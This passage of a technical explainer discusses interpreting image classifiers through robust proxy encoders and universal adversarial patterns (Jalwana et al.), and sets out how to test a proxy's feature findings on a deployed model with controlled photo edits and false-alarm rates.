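where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and φ is the copy. The attacker may also choose δ = 0, so the loss covers unmodified images as well. If the features stay close enough, the original final layer continues to work.

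This copy has an advantage over other robust proxies because anyone can measure how well each of its neurons matches the same neuron in the deployed model. If a neuron's activations in the two encoders have a correlation of 0.98 over photographs of birds and feeders, an explanation of the copy's neuron has a good chance of applying to the original. A correlation of 0.4 would be a warning that it may not. Like other adversarial training, this loss suppresses features that depend on faint patterns, so low correlations would show which of the deployed model's neurons need to be investigated directly. If the company replaces its encoder with the robust copy, the copy becomes the deployed model rather than a proxy for it.

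### Recognizable patterns from standard models

Some researchers dispute that a robust model is necessary for readable pictures. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, obtained recognizable patterns from standard VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 networks. An ordinary attack changes one image and can exploit quirks of that image. They instead looked for a single pattern *p* that moves many different images to the same class:

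$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{I}\big[P(K(I+p)\to \ell_{\text{target}})\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\|p\|_2\le 10,$$

where *K* is the classifier and *I* is drawn from a set of 256 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and one additional "seed" image.

The algorithm averages gradients over small batches of these images, giving extra weight to the seed, and updates the pattern until the average probability of the target class reaches 80%. It then passes the pattern alone through the network's convolutional layers, finds the regions that activate them most, strengthens those regions and removes the rest. The two stages alternate for 300 iterations. For VGG-16, the results included recognizable nails and centipedes, and different seeds gave different recognizable patterns. If spread evenly over the image, the permitted change would be under seven brightness steps per colour value, so people see the pattern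 clearly only after amplification.

Jalwana and colleagues argue that this weakens the case for a mismatch between standard networks and human perception. The evidence shows that standard networks have recognizable features, but not how much the networks use them. Requiring one pattern to work on hundreds of unrelated photographs favours features that work against any background, and a network could still base most of an ordinary prediction on faint details of the particular image. The evidence is also mostly visual and comes from a small number of displayed classes, and most examples use VGG-16, chosen because its patterns were clearer.

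Engstrom and colleagues' objection to constrained visualizations applies less strongly here, because the method doesn't require the pattern to look natural and the strengthening step uses only the network's own activations. The 80% target is also a partial test of reliance, because the pattern changes the deployed model's output on many photographs.

That test doesn't show whether the visible centipede or fine noise mixed in with it is responsible. To find out, one could blur the pattern enough to remove the noise, add it to new photographs and measure the probability again. If the probability stays near 80%, the visible shape is enough to produce the answer. If it falls sharply, the picture is as misleading as the visible change in the cone-projection example. Running the method on a standard ResNet-50's "hummingbird" class would also show whether a feeder appears without using a robust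 model.

### Testing a proxy's finding on the deployed model

Real photographs can test whether a feature matters to the model, whichever method suggested it. Farid and colleagues nearly completed such a test. Their counterfactuals suggested that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they lack the white head, mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas, and confuses closed-toe sandals with running shoes. They collected 50 photographs from the web for each error and found error rates of 88%, 74% and 48%. But they gave no rates for comparable photographs without the suspected cause. If the model also got 40% of open-toed sandals wrong, the closed toe would explain little of the 48% error rate.

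A full test starts with writing down a prediction about the deployed model before running it. For example, one might predict that the model will answer "hummingbird" at least 10 percentage points more often when a hummingbird feeder is added to garden photographs without birds than when a red lantern of the same size is added. The definition of the feature should cover everything the proxy responds to, which here includes red flowers as well as feeders.

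Researchers should take the photographs from a source compiled without either model's predictions, to avoid the selection problem in Spurious ImageNet. They then paste feeders into scenes without birds, to test whether feeders cause a false "hummingbird" label, and remove feeders from photographs of real hummingbirds, to test whether correct labels depend on them. For each original and its edited version, they record the label and the hummingbird score minus the highest other score.

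Every edit needs a control, because pasting creates edges and filling a gap creates blur. The lantern controls for adding a red object, and removing a same-sized patch of leaves controls for the filling. Suppose that, out of 100 garden scenes, 26 become "hummingbird" only with the feeder, 2 only with the lantern and 4 with either one. The feeder's effect is then 30% − 6%, or 24 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, and the prediction holds. Testing the model on a few dozen unedited photographs of feeders without birds would confirm that the effect doesn't depend on the editing. Subtracting the model's matching direction, as SpuFix does, could be a further check inside the network.

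To judge the proxy as a whole, researchers should test a random sample of everything the search found, including findings that look implausible, and report the share that fails. If 18 of 50 predictions fail, the estimated false-alarm rate is 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 49%. They should count cases without enough usable photographs separately. Running the same test on features found by searching a second standard model would give the baseline. To look for misses, researchers can test features suggested by occlusion or by the deployed model's own errors, then check how many of the confirmed features the proxy also relies on.
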